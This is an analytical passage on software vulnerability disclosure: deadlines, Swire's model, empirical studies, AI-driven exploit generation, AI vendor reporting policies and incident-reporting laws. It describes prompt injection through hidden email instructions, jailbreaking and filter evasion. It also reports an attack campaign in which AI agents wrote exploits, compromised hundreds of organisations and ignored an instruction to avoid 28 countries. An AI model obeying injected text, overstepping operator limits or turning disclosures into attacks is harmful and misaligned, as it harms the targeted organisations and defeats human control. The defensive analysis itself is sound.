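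The most influential deadline today is probably the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows. Project Zero is a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. At first, the team used its discretion to publish either after 90 days or when the vendor fixed the flaw. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reports that the team then began to wait the full 90 days by default, even if the fix came early, so vendors were no longer penalized with early publication for patching quickly.

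Project Zero changed its rule again in 2021, to a policy it calls "90+30". If the vendor fixes the flaw within 90 days, the team withholds the technical details for another 30 so that users can install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, users don't get the extra 30 days. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes the extra month as a cushion for businesses that need time to apply patches. The worms Culp cited had shown 20 years earlier that a patch protects nobody until people install it, and the extra month addresses that problem.

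Even 120 days can be too few if the software passes through several companies. For instance, a chip maker may fix its driver (the program that lets other software use the chip), but a phone owner remains exposed until the phone's manufacturer puts the new driver into an update. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". The manufacturer may not even know to expect a fix.

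Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has therefore announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out. It leaves out technical details, exploit code and anything else the team believes would significantly help someone find the flaw. Willis describes the notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He admits that it may bring unwelcome attention to vendors that supply users directly and so have no other company to warn, but says these vendors now account for a minority of the team's reports. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

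Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) page, which lists these notices, shows the policy still in use in November 2026. In one entry, the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The entry gives attackers little help, since most complex software has an unrepaired flaw most of the time, but it lets companies that build on macOS know when to expect news. Project Zero can give this early warning because it now releases different levels of detail about a flaw on different dates.

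### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Deadlines are a practical compromise, but they do not explain why disclosure should help in some cases and hurt in others. Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton administration on privacy, tried to explain this. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a mailing list post announcing his paper, Swire (2004) wrote that two slogans are often wrong: "no security through obscurity", which computer experts often repeated, and the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships", which military experts still followed.

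Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four combinations:

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Open source: outsiders find and repair mistakes in code that attackers could have studied anyway. | Information sharing: a warning is valuable to other defenders, but attackers could also use it. |
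| Little help to defenders | Public domain: everyone can already find the information. | Military: the enemy learns where the traps are, and nobody on the defending side needed to be told. |

Open-source software belongs in the top left only if attackers learn little that is new to them and the disclosure leads to better defences that also reach other people who need them. Swire argues that secrecy is more useful than open-source advocates admit, because one or more of these conditions often fails.

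How much attackers learn about a secret defence depends partly on how often they can try, so such a defence works best when each attack is in effect the first. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but it is much less use against someone who has seen it before. If that intruder tells friends where it is, they will avoid it too, even if they have never been near the house.

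Attacks on software usually differ greatly from first attacks. A person who owns a copy of a program can try thousands of ways to break it with almost no effort and post the successful one online. Swire compares this with video games, where players worldwide share secret routes and cheats soon after a game comes out. The defender must assume that many attackers will learn about any hidden weakness, so secrecy protects software less than it would protect a fortress.

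Defenders of common software also have trouble keeping a secret among themselves. Swire argues that if Microsoft tried to tell only its authorised representatives how to fix a flaw in its email program Outlook, thousands or even millions of people would need to know, and one of them would probably leak it. An army can identify its soldiers and order them to change a defence, but a software vendor often doesn't know who its users are and can't make them install anything. Swire therefore expects disclosure to help most when many unconnected people need the information and nobody can send it to them privately.

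The model also supports withholding some things. Passwords and encryption keys should stay secret. So should many methods of surveillance, because an intruder may pass a hidden camera without noticing it, whereas one who falls into a pit learns where it is. If the owner later publishes the camera's pictures, intruders can work out where it was. A company that explains exactly how it detected an attack takes a similar risk.

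Swire also found a reason to delay publication until a patch is ready. Security experts told him that news of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers followed a script and could not continue if one step failed. A short period of secrecy could therefore protect people, even if it would not stop a determined government. AI that lets unskilled attackers repair a failed script would weaken this argument.

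Critics questioned whether the important quantities were as clear as they looked in the model. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected to Swire's idea of a program that freezes when someone attacks it, because an attacker can restart it. In an exchange that Aitel (2004) quotes, Swire answered that this is not always possible, for example when the program runs on another person's system and the attacker has only occasional access. So the argument for openness is stronger for software people install on their own machines than for a service a company runs behind its own defences.

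Measuring what attackers learn is harder still. Swire, commenting on a critique by the security specialist Adam Shostack, agreed that it is often difficult to estimate. They also discussed whether attackers are like investors in an efficient stock market, who already know everything relevant. An investor needs better information than everyone else to make money, but an attacker may need only a rough idea and then experiment until something works. Swire thought that if this was right, attackers would already know more than he had assumed, which weakens the case for secrecy. But it also means that even a partial description of a flaw they don't know about could be enough for them to start experimenting.

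### A simple inequality

The two sides of Swire's model can be put into one rule. Someone should share a detail if

harm averted > harm added

Both sides are expected harms, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. The left side covers attacks that people prevent because they know the detail. The right side covers only attacks that would not have happened without the disclosure.

For a software flaw, the harm added is roughly

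N × (1 − f) × p × h

where N is the number of organisations that use the program, f is the share of them that have installed the fix, p is the increase in an unprotected organisation's chance of a break-in, and h is the average harm from a break-in.

Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program, and a researcher is considering publishing a technical description of a flaw in it. Makers of similar programs would recognise and repair the same flaw in their own products, which would prevent 40 break-ins among their customers. But attackers would also read the description, and the chance of a break-in at each organisation without the fix would rise by 10 percentage points. Each break-in costs $100,000.

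| | 10% have the fix | 80% have the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations still exposed | 900 | 200 |
| Break-ins added | 90 | 20 |
| Harm added | $9 million | $2 million |
| Break-ins averted | 40 | 40 |
| Harm averted | $4 million | $4 million |
| Overall effect of publishing | $5 million more harm | $2 million less harm |

The description is the same in both columns. Publishing it becomes worthwhile once more than 60% of the organisations have the fix, because fewer than 400 are then exposed and publication leads to fewer than 40 extra break-ins.

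The answer also depends heavily on what attackers already know. If many of them have already found the flaw, publication might raise the chance of a break-in by only 3 percentage points. It would then add 27 break-ins even if just 10% of organisations had the fix, and the researcher should publish at once. Much of the quarrel between Culp and Schneier was about the size of this increase. Culp thought publication gave attackers weapons they would not otherwise have had, while Schneier thought they often had them already. Ranum mainly doubted that publication prevented much harm.

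The example leaves out two effects of timing. While the researcher waits for more organisations to install the fix, customers of the other makers remain exposed, and some of the 40 break-ins may happen. If no fix exists yet, publication may make the vendor produce one sooner, protecting people who would otherwise have kept using the flawed program. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure the size of such effects.

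### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes

The clearest evidence that publicity puts pressure on vendors comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT with those of SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source developers were quicker than closed-source companies.

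A month is a large gain if attackers are already using a flaw. But the researchers could not randomly assign which flaws became public, and people who publish a flaw immediately may choose different kinds of flaws, or different vendors, from people who wait. The researchers also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not handled, and suggested that CERT's good contacts and technical analysis might be the reason. If so, the way someone reports a flaw affects how quickly vendors respond, apart from any fear of publicity.

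The result also depends on making the right statistical adjustments. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, used records from 2001 to 2003 to plot how long software flaws in the data went unpatched. The unadjusted curves did not fit the popular belief that vendors act faster after public disclosure. A simple plot ignores differences between the flaws, so it does not refute the estimate, but it is a reason not to treat the 29 days as constant across vendors.

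Some independent evidence supports Schneier's explanation of why vendors respond. Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2005 that software companies lost market value when someone disclosed a flaw in their products. A vendor's share price gives it a reason to care about a problem that otherwise mainly harms its customers. All this evidence concerns when vendors release patches, but users benefit only when they install them. In 2003, the security researcher Eric Rescorla found that a large share of users still had not taken adequate precautions weeks after information about a flaw became available.

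### Whether disclosure brings more attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet to attract attackers. A honeypot has no ordinary users, which makes attacks easier to recognise. The researchers chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public catalogue and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, they classed each vulnerability as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

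They first looked at how the number of attacks changed when a flaw became public, using flaws that were still secret as a comparison group. Publication was associated with 0.74 more attacks per computer per day. The release of a patch was associated with 0.48 fewer attacks if the flaw was already public and 0.25 more if it was secret, presumably because attackers could study the patch to see what it repaired. The margin of error for the 0.25 increase was too large to rule out no effect.

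A second method compared each flaw with itself over time and adjusted for when and where the attacks occurred. It gave a smaller increase of 0.11 attacks after publication. It also showed attacks rising by 0.17 when a patch came out for a published flaw, whereas the first method had shown a fall. When the researchers accounted for the time since each event, patching a known flaw again reduced attacks, although they slowly increased afterwards. The finding that publication attracts attacks is therefore more reliable than any single estimate of a patch's effect.

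The study also suggests that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after one was published with a patch. If so, a vendor can't reveal nothing until everyone is safe, because the patch itself reveals information about the flaw.

These results rest on few cases, since only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots are also poor at catching attackers who target a particular company, because such attackers have no reason to visit them. The sample came from a catalogue of published flaws, so even the "secret" ones later became public. The study therefore provides no evidence about flaws that only attackers ever found.

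Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras came closer to observing that hidden group in *Before We Knew It* (2012). They searched the security company Symantec's records from ordinary users' computers for files that had exploited a flaw before anyone disclosed it. They found attacks that had gone on for months before disclosure, and a steep rise in attacks afterwards. This supports both Schneier's point that some attackers have a head start and Culp's point that many more join in once a flaw is public. The early attackers are usually few and choose their targets, while later attacks can reach anyone who has not installed the patch.

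This kind of before-and-after comparison cannot show how much publication contributed to the rise. Attackers might have passed the flaw around anyway, and a sudden increase in attacks may lead someone to discover and disclose it. The researchers could also recognise only attacks on flaws that eventually became known, so they probably missed some attacks on flaws that stayed secret.

A larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws disclosed straight to the public, known as full disclosure, with flaws that researchers first reported to vendors or security companies. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Under full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The difference was greater when people were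 reporting many flaws at once, which suggests that attackers may take advantage of busy security staff.

The total number of attacks was about the same, however. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws both started and ended earlier. In the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra attribute this to defenders also acting sooner, which led attackers to give up and move on to other flaws. They warn against concluding that limited disclosure is better. In terms of the inequality, full disclosure seems to make attacks happen earlier more than it adds to them. That can still do extra damage, because more computers lack a fix when attacks come early, so the same number of attempts may lead to more successful break-ins.

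Alerts record attempted attacks, so the study does not establish whether more break-ins succeeded. The flaws that people disclosed in full were also not a random sample. A researcher may go public because a flaw is easy to exploit or already under attack, and attacks on it would then start early regardless. The conclusion that defenders acted sooner is also an inference from the fact that attacks stopped. Ransbotham and Mitra add that the choice of policy may hurt poorer or less sophisticated groups more. Even if publication is better overall, small organisations that patch slowly can still suffer most of the harm.

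### Whether finding flaws improves security at all

In 2004, Rescorla raised a more basic doubt about whether flaws were worth finding and publishing at all. As Arora, Nandkumar and Telang summarise his argument, software does not improve much as people find its flaws, so the benefit does not justify the downsides of disclosure.

The argument is strongest if a program contains a huge number of flaws. Repairing one then leaves attackers with almost as many as before, and they were unlikely to have found that one. Publishing the flaw would mainly endanger people who are slow to install the patch. If a program has relatively few flaws, each repair makes a noticeable difference, and attackers are more likely to find the same flaws as researchers.

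Andy Ozment, partly in joint work with Stuart Schechter, looked for evidence on both points in the history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers emphasize security. In his University of Cambridge dissertation, he found signs that people were discovering flaws in it at a decreasing rate. He also found what he called "strong anecdotal evidence" that people working separately do discover the same flaws.

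The rate would fall if repairs were using up the supply of flaws. It could also fall because fewer people were looking, or because the remaining flaws were harder to find, which would itself be some protection. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, since its developers care more about security than most. The evidence counters Rescorla's claim that finding flaws does little for software quality, at least for one carefully maintained program. It does not show that finding flaws improves software whose makers add new code faster than they repair the old.

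Independent rediscovery matters more for the choice between secrecy and disclosure. If two honest researchers can find the same flaw, an attacker can too, and a vendor that keeps it secret risks its customers' safety. But anecdotes cannot establish how often rediscovery happens. If it is rare for a certain kind of flaw, attackers learn most of what they know about that flaw from publication, so delaying publication until users have the fix is worth much more.

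## How attackers learn from disclosures about AI systems

An attacker usually has to take four steps to turn a published detail into a new attack. Suppose Alder AI, the invented developer whose server ran a doctored recipe file, names the program that processed the file and explains what it gets wrong. Someone who wants to use this against other companies must then:

1. Read the disclosure and work out exactly where the flaw is.
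2. Reproduce the attack on a copy of the program until it works reliably.
3. Adapt it to a real target, which may run a different version or have other defences.
4. Find companies that use the program and have not fixed it.

If Alder publishes the doctored file, a reader can start looking for targets almost immediately, whereas a statement saying only that an outsider got into its network gives the reader nothing to reproduce.

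Reproducing an attack used to take skill and patience, which stopped many people from doing it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, says that a shortage of experts used to limit exploit development more than any other part of an N-day attack, and that AI has largely removed this limit. It adds that attackers still need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

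AI agents can also do some of the work of turning a disclosed flaw into an attack. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise analysed. On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred agents to work on attacking a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents built a test system, wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and took a list of targets from a service that scans the internet. They broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, and they ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

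### The time and cost of writing an exploit

Several research groups have measured how well AI can reproduce flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a system that divides the work among several agents. According to *FORGE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 flaws at an average cost of $2.77. It ran out of time or money on 198 of them and could not set up the vulnerable software for another 110.

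Results depend heavily on which flaws the researchers choose. In an early test that *FORGE* cites, agents running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws from their descriptions, but in another the best system exploited only 13% of 40 critical flaws in web applications. In October 2025, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* found that agents did well on simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login. It concluded that the method was not yet practical.

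Costs have since fallen further. *NICE* (2026) gave an inexpensive model only a flaw's catalogue number and let it look up the rest, at an average cost of $0.73 per flaw. Even when the agent failed, it could leave a substantial draft for a person to finish. The agent could study published demonstrations, so the result mostly shows how cheap reusing public work has become. Defenders also benefit, because they can check whether a flaw affects them and whether a repair has worked.

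Xiao and colleagues set a harder task. They gave Anthropic's models a security patch and roughly what an attacker would have on the day it became public, without internet access. The most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced these results:

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel (the core of the system) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
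| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time taken | Just under 1 hour for the first, about 12 hours for all 8 | Up to 5.7 hours for each exploit |
| Cost per exploit | Not reported | About $2,000 |
| Time for the fix to reach users | Median of 19 days until release | About 7 days to reach 90% of devices in a typical managed fleet |

By comparison, the average wait for a first attack on a patched flaw in the honeypot study was 16 days. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. Vendors designed their gradual patch rollouts for roughly that pace. Firefox's developers also put fixes in a public code repository before most users can install them, which gives attackers a head start.

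The tests did not cover a whole attack. The researchers tested Firefox's engine separately from the rest of the browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who already has ordinary access to the machine. Anthropic had also switched off its models' safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker, publicly available model, produced two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. But Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) noted that some freely available models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos. Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Google found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them.

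An attacker may not need the patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw in open-source software "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. This is a single case, and agents can search open-source code more easily than code they cannot read. Still, it suggests that leaving the exploit out of a notice protects people less than it used to if the notice says where to look and no fix exists. Project Zero's early notices give little more than a product's name, and they are safe only if attackers can't do much with that.

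Some vendors have begun to publish less about minor flaws. The networking equipment maker Cisco may no longer issue separate notices for some lower-risk flaws that it finds itself, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco refines its risk-based vulnerability disclosure for the AI era*. Instead, it plans to tell customers which version to install, and it may add details later. Cisco will still give full details of flaws that are critical, already under attack or likely to be exploited.

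This may spare customers from reading hundreds of notices, but it will not hide much from an attacker whose AI can study the patch. It also depends on the vendor judging the risk correctly. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's ratings assume human attackers.

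### The interval before the first attack

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do. Records of real attacks are harder to interpret because analysts measure from different starting points. Google's analysts calculate the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this average was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks typically began before the patch came out.

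These figures do not necessarily show that attackers are learning from disclosures faster. Someone who exploits a flaw before its patch exists has usually found it independently, bought it or heard about it privately, so publication taught that attacker little. AI was not necessarily responsible either. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, states that most successful intrusions in 2025 still resulted from basic human and systemic failures (Kutscher, 2026).

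The security company VulnCheck instead measures from the day a flaw enters the public catalogue, and counts only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives its figures for 2024 and 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) covers 495 flaws from the first half of 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
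| First exploited on or before publication day | 23.6% | 29% | 23.4% |
| First exploited 1 to 31 days after publication | – | 9% | 15% |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | – | 120 days | 80 days |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited by publication day rose and then fell back, but attackers started using published flaws sooner. This pattern would fit AI mainly helping people reproduce attacks from public information, but better detection or a change in which flaws attackers prefer could also explain it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded more firmly that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

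AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. VulnCheck notes that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in other organisations' software. Only 126 had led to published catalogue entries, and attackers were known to have exploited one. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that the evidence so far suggests frontier AI helps defenders strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws before the maker does. That advantage lasts only if users install the patches before attackers work out which flaws they fix.

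### Whether AI weaknesses can be fixed

Before AI agents could write exploits, some researchers warned that the usual disclosure rules might not fit AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to prevent misuse. They thought AI researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security, where disclosure often favours defenders.

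How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and use it. Publication matters most for attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. AI agents are changing who is in this group, because they let less skilled people use a technical description and let some who once needed one find the flaw without it.

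Publication helps defenders only if a solution exists and reaches the people who need it. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since the maker can write a patch and distribute it widely. People who misuse AI research may instead exploit the habits of people and institutions, for example by making fake video more convincing, and no patch can fix those habits. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research that could be used to harm society, but the same test can be applied to attacks on AI developers.

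Coordinated disclosure still makes sense for ordinary software flaws because the developer can fix them and tell customers to upgrade, as JFrog could with Artifactory. Users have less time to install the fix, however. Many attacks on AI products exploit flaws of this kind. VulnCheck lists known exploitation of model-building tools, agents and AI gateways, the programs that pass requests between users and models.

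A filter can make a weakness in a model's behaviour harder to exploit without removing it. Suppose Alder's customer-support assistant reads incoming emails and sometimes obeys instructions hidden in them, a problem called prompt injection. Alder adds a filter that blocks 90% of malicious emails. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 has an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. A filter that blocks 99% cuts this to 18%, but an attacker who can send 500 emails will still almost certainly succeed.

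In the inequality for sharing a detail, waiting for people to install a fix gradually reduces the harm that publication adds, but waiting may achieve much less with a weakness like this. Bieringer and colleagues explain that attackers often have dozens or even hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to a model's input, and that each new defence tends to start a search for inputs it does not cover. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, called disclosure datasets. Developers would have time to add other protections before each batch came out, and could use the batch to strengthen their next models.

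The contrast has exceptions. Alder could make an ordinary software change that prevents its assistant from opening other customers' records. A successful hidden instruction would then do little damage, and Alder could publish the attack. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also update it for every user at once, which is easier than getting thousands of companies to install a patch. If people have downloaded the model, though, the developer cannot recall the old copies. Whether a fix exists therefore depends on the system around the model and on who controls it.

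### What AI vendors accept as a vulnerability

AI companies' policies reflect this uncertainty. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handled reports of vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. The paper found that 46 vendors clarified how to report such problems and 115 accepted security reports but did not mention AI. It classed the other 103 as restrictive. Of these, 96 had no public channel for any security report, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI flaws.

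Vendors were most willing to accept reports of familiar kinds of harm. They counted unauthorised access to data as a valid vulnerability in all nine mentions of it, and prompt injection in ten of 14. They counted jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to ignore its safeguards, in only three of 11. Google said that jailbreaking affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it "may be completely infeasible". OpenAI wrote that model safety issues cannot be "fixed directly", and directed people to a separate channel that paid no rewards.

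Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, had patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. The survey's findings may also be out of date, because it covers policy changes only up to August 2025 and vendors had been updating their policies quickly. But coordinated disclosure requires someone to receive the private report. A researcher who finds a weakness in a product from one of the 96 vendors without a channel may have to choose between publishing it and keeping quiet. Even with a channel, an application's maker may be unable to fix a model that another company supplied, so Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward such reports or disclose whose model they use.

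### What attackers gain from knowing about a defence

When developers can reduce a weakness but not remove it, keeping their defences secret might seem safer. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tried to measure how much attackers gain from knowing only whether a model's developer has defended it.

The researchers studied models that recognise images. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model misidentifies it. An attacker who cannot access the target model can prepare the image on a substitute and hope that it also fools the target. They ran nine such attacks on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models, some of which were built to resist this kind of attack.

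Attackers generally did better when the substitute model they prepared attacks on matched the target. On CIFAR-10, attacks prepared on a defended model raised the error rate of defended targets by 8.1 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for attacks prepared on an undefended model. Against undefended targets, the increases were 19.3 points for attacks prepared on a defended model and 71.4 for those prepared on an undefended one.

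The researchers then used game theory to compare two situations. In one, the developer and the attacker choose without knowing what the other has done. In the other, the attacker learns the developer's choice first. For one of the attacks on ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues measured these error rates:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prepared on an undefended model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
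| Attack prepared on a defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the attacker will know whether the model is defended, the developer should defend it. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the model gets 36.41% of the images wrong. If the choice is secret, the developer can do slightly better by choosing at random and leaving the model undefended about 22% of the time. The expected error rate then falls to 36.07%, because the attacker can't be sure of using a substitute that matches the model. Knowing the developer's choice therefore lets the attacker raise the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

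This knowledge helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the knowledge helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10.

These effects are small, and secrecy helps only if the developer sometimes leaves the model undefended, which few developers would want to do with a product. The study also covers only image classifiers and attackers who get one try. Someone attacking a chatbot can often send many messages and learn about its defences from the replies. However, the attacker in the study learned only that a defence existed. A disclosure explaining how a filter works, or which inputs it misses, could help an attacker far more, but the researchers did not test this.

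Hall and colleagues argue against relying on such secrecy, because an unpublished flaw remains and attackers may still find it. They add that published attacks teach other designers which mistakes to avoid, especially if the researchers suggest a remedy. AI strengthens the case against secrecy by making hidden flaws easier to search for, so attackers are more likely to find them, but it also makes careless publication more dangerous.

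The two groups differ mainly over how much weight to give the short-term benefit of secrecy. In their game, Fenaux and colleagues assume a fixed set of defences and calculate what an attacker gains in the next attack. Hall and colleagues focus more on how outside scrutiny improves defences over time, which the game leaves out. Developers can act on both points by publishing how an attack succeeded and what they have repaired, while withholding the exact settings of their current filters.

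### Incident reports as material for AI

Attackers may also learn from disclosures without reading them. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks on clients, argues that every public description of a technique can end up in models' training data. A model could then help people carry out attacks they lacked the skill to develop from the original description.

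Fussell offers no measurements, and the experiments described above provide only indirect evidence. Some of the models' skill presumably comes from the security research in their training data. But none of the experiments compared similar models trained with and without such material, so how much published attack reports contribute is unknown. Any one report also adds very little to decades of public writing. The Windows flaws in Anthropic's test became public after the models' training data ended, so Mythos Preview cannot have learned about them in training. It wrote its exploits using the patches, Microsoft's short notices and its general skill.

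There is much better evidence that agents can use a disclosure by reading it during an attack. The agents in the *NICE* experiments looked up public information about each flaw. Those in the August campaign exploited flaws that had been public for only four days, which were almost certainly too recent to be in the model's training data. If developers removed attack reports from their training data, agents could still find them on the web.

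Fussell expects experts to respond by sharing their most advanced work in small, vetted groups. He thinks this would keep new techniques useful to professionals for longer and give trusted defenders earlier and more detailed information. He acknowledges that newcomers would find it harder to learn, and that security teams that depend on public research would have to invest in private partnerships.

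## What mandatory cyber incident reporting has shown so far

Under coordinated disclosure, a company still chooses most of what it reveals about an attack and when. Several governments limit that choice by requiring companies to report certain cyber incidents within days. Separate laws now cover the largest AI developers, but the general rules can also apply to a developer that has public shareholders, sells software in Europe or pays a ransom in Australia. Some of the general rules are older than the AI laws, so researchers know more about their effects.

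### Five sets of rules

The table compares five regimes. A CSIRT is a computer security incident response team. In the EU, it is usually a national body that helps organisations deal with attacks.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Required detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | A company that files with the SEC decides that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors | 4 business days after that decision | The public | Nature, scope, timing and likely impact |
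| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), not yet in force | A substantial incident at a critical infrastructure organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | A federal agency | Systems affected, flaws exploited and techniques used, as far as known |
| EU NIS2 directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector, such as energy, health or cloud computing | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National CSIRT or regulator | Severity, impact and any indicators of compromise, then the likely cause |
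| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | National CSIRTs and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | The product, the general nature of the flaw and exploit, and steps users can take, then details of the fix |
| Australian ransomware payment reports | A business with turnover above A$3 million, or an operator of certain critical infrastructure, pays a ransom | 72 hours after the payment | The Australian government | The attack, the demand, the payment and any messages exchanged with the attacker |

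These regimes are at different stages. The SEC rule has applied to most companies since December 2023, and the Australian duty since May 2025. EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but Germany's version took effect only on 6 December 2025, according to *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026), a briefing from the German law firm SZA. The European Commission has since proposed adding a requirement that organisations say, if asked, whether they paid a ransom, how much and to whom, as SZA explained in August 2026.

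CIRCIA is the furthest behind. Congress passed it in 2022 but left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which missed its legal deadline for writing them. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* reported in July 2026 that CISA expected to finish the rule within two months. According to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, CISA sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, with the deadlines fixed but the range of organisations covered still open. The review was still pending on 10 November, when Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that CISA had begun asking for more technical detail on its existing form. The form now uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which makes reports easier to compare.

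The deadlines also run from different events. Suppose all the rules on incidents applied to Alder AI, the invented developer, and that it discovered its break-in on a Monday morning. Under NIS2, it would owe the authorities a warning by Tuesday morning and a fuller notice by Thursday morning. The SEC's four business days would begin only when Alder decided that the break-in was material. If it decided on Friday, it would have to tell investors by the following Thursday. That deadline would fall two weeks later if Alder reasonably needed another two weeks to work out what the intruder had taken.

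A company covered by several regimes may therefore have to describe the same attack several times while still removing the intruder. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). To make candour safer, CIRCIA also exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and forbids regulators to base enforcement on information they obtained only through a report. A company that files with the SEC has no such protection, because the filing is public and investors can sue if it misleads them.

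### What the SEC rule asks for and leaves out

The SEC adopted its rule in July 2023, by three votes to two. A company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If it is, the company must file a notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which US companies use to announce important events between regular reports. If the company does not yet know the full impact, it must say so and amend the notice later.

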